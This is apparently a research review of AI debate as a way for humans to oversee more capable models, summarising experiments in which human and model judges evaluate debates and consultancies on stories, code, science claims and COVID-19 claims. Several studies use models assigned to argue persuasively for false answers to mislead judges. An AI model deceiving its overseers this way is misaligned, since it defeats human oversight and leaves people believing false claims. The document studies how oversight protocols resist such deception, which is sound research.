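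Models seem to respond to the quality of an argument as well as to how many others support it. Zhao and colleagues took questions that had received both right and wrong initial answers, and showed a model either a correct or an incorrect rationale written by another model. The two rationales were equally long, with every mention of the answers removed. On GPQA, both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B favoured the right answer more after reading the correct rationale. This fits the balanced GPQA results for disagreement resolution, in which the correct side won more often than chance.

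Jiang and colleagues tested discussion under especially favourable conditions. They kept only questions that only one of two models had answered correctly, so every question had a correct answer to recover and a simple vote would always have been tied. They did not sample each model several more times and take a majority vote, so they cannot tell whether discussion is worth the computation it uses. A discussion that lasts all five turns uses 12 model responses, enough for six independent answers from each model.

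### Keeping the disagreement in front of the judge

Models can cooperate without having to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of exchange. In competitive debate, each side tries to win. In consensus-seeking debate, the models revise their answers toward agreement. In the paper's own collaborative version, each model adds evidence the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points and names possible weaknesses in its own case. A judge then reads the whole exchange, including any remaining disagreement.

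The task was to detect errors in GPT-4's responses, and the experiment did not use GPQA. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the experiment did not test a weaker judge. The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall.

| Models | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
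| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |

Collaborative debate scored highest of the three formats, but with the weaker partner it still did worse than GPT-4o mini alone. For the stronger pair, it also beat majority voting using the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues noticed that in consensus-seeking debate, a strong model often gave up a correct judgment when its partner was weaker. Claude did the same in the puzzle about making 24.

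Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that collaborative debate is best and competitive debate worst. This ranking is less informative than it looks, because their definitions assume the worst possible outcome of competition and the best possible outcome of the other two. As the researchers acknowledge, a competitive debater could send the judge messages that carry no information, but it could also expose a real error.

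Their argument against consensus is more useful. If judges reason perfectly, one who sees only what the models agree on can never do better than one who also sees what they disputed. Disagreement resolution loses some of this information when it stops at the first agreement and asks the judge to check the models' final reasoning. An experimenter could restore it by also showing the judge the two opening arguments and the reason one model gave for switching. It would be useful to measure on GPQA how often the judge then rejects wrong answers the models share, and how often it rejects correct ones.

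## What happens when people judge

Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, but most of the evidence comes from model judges, which are much cheaper to run. In the largest recent experiment, Carro and colleagues collected verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from models. Experiments with human judges have used questions about stories, computer code, law, surgery and general facts, but none has used graduate-level science questions.

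### Reading comprehension

In the earliest tests, run in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates on the QuALITY stories made human judges more accurate.

Longer debates between skilled people did help. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of the debaters from the university's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates, significantly more often than after consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0. The team tried AI debaters too, but they argued much worse than people.

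By 2024, models could serve as debaters. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could not read the story scored 88% after debates between models, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. People who can read the story score about 89%, only slightly more than the judges did after debates. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best.

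These results are a poor guide to science questions because the debates involved an information gap. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the QuALITY debates, it was knowledge of one story. Verified quotations gave the judges part of that knowledge, but they can't give a non-chemist years of training.

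### Non-programmers judging code

A later project at New York University tried to create a real capability gap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with five judges who could not program. The judges saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, one correct and one generated by GPT-4, and had to choose the correct one. They could question the models and use a search engine.

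| Pilot | Questions | Debaters and consultants | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The project's author did not regard this as a negative result for debate. The experiment was meant to simulate AI systems that can exploit a non-expert, so a consultant defending a wrong answer should have fooled the judges often. It rarely did, which suggested that the models were not persuasive enough for the test to be valid.

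On the easy questions, the false arguments were often absurd. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world". The consultant had to defend an answer of 1 and claimed that the sentence met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. Claude often refused to defend wrong answers to easy questions or switched sides. Harder questions reduced this problem, but debaters with correct answers also made more mistakes on them. The team also gave each model a step-by-step record of the program's execution, altered where necessary to fit the wrong answer, but this helped only slightly.

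Some questions required no programming knowledge, and one judge reported working through the computation alone. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates came from a question where a little knowledge could mislead a judge. The function in that question looks as if it converts 8 to base 3, which would give 22, but one line subtracts where a conversion would divide, so the function returns 222.

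The consultancy score in the second pilot is also less impressive than it looks. The judges' average confidence in the correct answer was 65.6% when the consultant was right, 87.5% when the consultant was wrong and 70% overall. These averages imply that only two of the ten consultants defended a wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80%.

Judges made only one or two searches per session, and some searched for a variable name, which has no meaning outside the program. This worried the author, because a dishonest debater could in principle invent a consistent but false account of how Python works, which only an outside source would expose. One commenter suggested that judges ask both models what to search for. This could also help on science questions, as long as the deciding fact is written down somewhere.

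### Unfamiliar facts about science and technology

Carro and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using simpler questions and stronger debaters. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and 3D-printed organs. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

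The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each took part in only one session:

1. The participant chose between two general statements about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist.
2. The participant chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant read a debate or questioned a consultant.
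4. The participant answered an attention check, chose between specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 after excluding those who failed the attention check or finished too quickly. They told participants not to look anything up.

| Protocol | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
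|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in judges' accuracy (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests) and raised their average confidence from 58 to 68. Consultancy raised confidence more, from 57 to 73, but made no significant difference to accuracy, which is a bad combination for oversight.

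The counts in the table also show that an opponent was useful mainly because it kept people from being talked out of a correct answer. Debate misled only 11% of the people who had started with the right answer, compared with 44% in consultancy. It corrected 35% of those who had started with the wrong answer, slightly fewer than consultancy's 41%.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, which left more room for improvement. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates on the same statements and gave a verdict before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, but neither rise was significant after correction. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a paired margin of error of about five points.

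In the main debate group, accuracy rose most among people who began with a false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Among those who began with a true general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only about a quarter of the verdicts met that threshold. A developer could use only these for training, but would have to discard most of the verdicts it had paid for.

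### Whether the benefit carries over to related claims

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who read about United States policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim before the debate and 58.4% on the second claim after it.

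The data from Carro and colleagues do not establish that this benefit transfers, although they describe it that way. The final score was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), and its confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%. They note that accuracy on the related claims was almost the same as in the main debate group, but it could have been anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher, so a large loss in transfer is still possible.

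Even a clear result would have shown only a modest form of transfer. The debaters had to argue in line with a general position, so the debate about supersonic aircraft covered whether they had ever carried passengers. A reader who accepted that they had could answer the question about the accident without any new reasoning. Learning to judge one chemistry debate better after reading another would be much harder.

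### Groups of human judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate but never met. A majority vote was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the majority vote.

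Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, in whichever direction the individual judges already lean. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each judge is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time; when each is right 59% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time. A 14-point gain for individuals becomes a 21-point gain for groups, even though the debates were no more informative. The group results also reuse verdicts from the other experiments, so they are not separate evidence that debate works.

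Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy in two experiments. In one, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose by three points, which was not significant, and confidence again rose by five.

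### The same debates with model judges

The researchers gave the same debates to several language models. The table shows the models' accuracy when they had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
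| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a real contrast, but most of the models it tested already had the relevant knowledge and so had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after reading the debates but was still about 20 points more accurate than the people. Gemma-3-4B is more worrying, because its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after a debate that helped people.

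The researchers imitated people with mistaken beliefs by instructing models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy hardly changed overall, because debate pushed the model toward whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one.

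A model told to hold a false belief differs from a person who is mistaken. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from an assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that some of the results may show how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

Increasing the number of model judges on a panel from three to seven made no significant difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Discussion helped only in a panel of seven that mixed models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

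### How far these questions are from GPQA

The questions in this experiment were unfamiliar but not graduate-level. One asked whether the supercomputer Frontier, completed in 2022, was the first public exascale machine or the first petascale one. Anyone with a search engine could probably have answered it in a minute, whereas GPQA's non-experts got most questions wrong even with web access.

The debates were also easier to judge than most science debates would be. In the supersonic debate, the debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can decide between them immediately. In the fermion debate, a judge needs to know how three spin states behave, which few people know.

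Carro and colleagues say that their task was structurally simple and that its difficulty came from the content, not from long chains of reasoning. They wrote the statements from published sources and did not have specialists check them. The experiment shows that people can use a debate to choose between two accounts of a fact, but it does not test whether they can find the false step in a derivation.

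### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong views about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 sceptics, and had them judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Judges could ask questions during the three rounds.

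| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges. Among sceptics, the lead was about five points and not significant, because sceptics also improved in consultancy. Holding mainstream views did not make people much better at judging specific claims, since the two groups began only two points apart in the debate sessions.

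The pattern of changed answers closely matches the one in the study by Carro and colleagues. Among mainstream judges, both protocols corrected just over 40% of wrong first answers. Consultancy overturned 36% of right first answers, compared with 13% for debate. In the worst case, when mainstream judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer.

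Two experiments with different topics, models and participants gave similar results for the effect of adding an opponent. Neither study included open consultancy, in which the consultant would argue for a false answer much less often.

Rahman and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when it adopted one participant's beliefs and background and the debaters knew what these were. The COVID-19 claims are closer to science than the QuALITY stories, but the debaters again had an information advantage, this time from reference sources, and the task was to check a single claim.

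### Answering when they know and deferring when they do not

A person working with an AI system can do better than either could alone without ever noticing a mistake by the system. The person can do this by answering the familiar questions and accepting the system's answers to the rest.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this strategy in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. People who chatted with a language model about MMLU exam questions had scored higher than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought that questioning the model closely had helped. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse results. People took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they did not consult the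 model at all. This pattern is only suggestive, because harder questions may have prompted longer conversations.

A simple calculation shows why the strategy stops working as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions, and the model is right on a fraction m of all questions, whether or not the person knows them. The pair's accuracy is then:

k + (1 − k)m

This exceeds the model's accuracy by k(1 − m). If the person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time, the pair scores 80%, a gain of five points. If the model is right 96% of the time, the gain is 0.8 points. Even that is optimistic, because the person usually doesn't know the answers to the few questions a strong model gets wrong, and so accepts its errors.

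If GPQA's non-experts know about 12% of the answers, as their scores suggest, this strategy would add only about half a percentage point to the accuracy of a model that is right 96% of the time.

### Experiments that discouraged simple deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the model was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

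The first experiment is the closest any study with human judges has come to debate on expert questions without a hidden text. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes it in full. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read two model-written arguments before the chat, one for each answer. The arguments did not respond to each other, so this was closer to double consultancy than to a debate with rebuttals.

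| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Reading the two arguments did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy, and neither group did better than the model alone. The arguments did help on questions the model had answered wrongly, and people who read them moved less toward the model's answer. Oversight needs this kind of help, but this result came from an exploratory analysis. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

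The researchers examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, combined information from several questions, or both. Some non-experts can therefore catch a model's mistakes, at least when the model is as inconsistent as GPT-3.5.

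In the second experiment, 106 people answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Specialists thought only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

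Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The experiment did not include a debate, which would have supplied such reasoning.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. The study by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its consultants defended assigned answers instead of choosing their own. It also does not report how accurate Claude Opus 4.5 was on the statements. Since several weaker models scored above 84% before any debate, people who asked Opus directly and accepted its answer would probably have been right much more often than people who judged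 after a debate, 58% of whom were right.

### What a GPQA study with human judges would need

There appears to be no published study in which people judge debates on GPQA, although Bowman proposed one in 2023. The experiments above suggest what such a study would require.

The judges should resemble GPQA's own non-experts, who can follow technical arguments but do not know the answer. They could use the web but not AI models. Each judge should record an answer and a confidence rating before seeing any argument, so the researchers can count how many answers each protocol changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

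The dishonest debaters must be persuasive. The coding pilots failed largely because their dishonest debaters were not. Consultancy, in which people hear only the case for one answer, offers a simple check. If people still reject most wrong answers, the debaters are too weak to test how much an opponent helps. The researchers would probably need helpful-only models to produce persuasive dishonest debaters.

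At least four conditions would be useful: judges working alone, debate, double consultancy and open consultancy. People would remember a question they had already judged, so each question would need a different judge under each protocol.

Testing all four protocols with human judges would take a large but manageable amount of time. GPQA's non-experts would be right about 56% of the time with two options. Detecting a rise to 66% with 80% power would take about 370 verdicts per protocol, or 1,480 for all four. At 45 minutes per verdict, that is about 1,100 hours. The total would be somewhat higher because verdicts on the same question are not independent, so more of them would be needed. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judges' time on reading comprehension.

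Open consultancy would be the hardest condition to beat, because a judge could score about 96% by agreeing with a leading model every time. The researchers would therefore also need questions that the model gets wrong, and Diamond has too few. To get more, they could use an older model as the consultant or take questions from Humanity's Last Exam.
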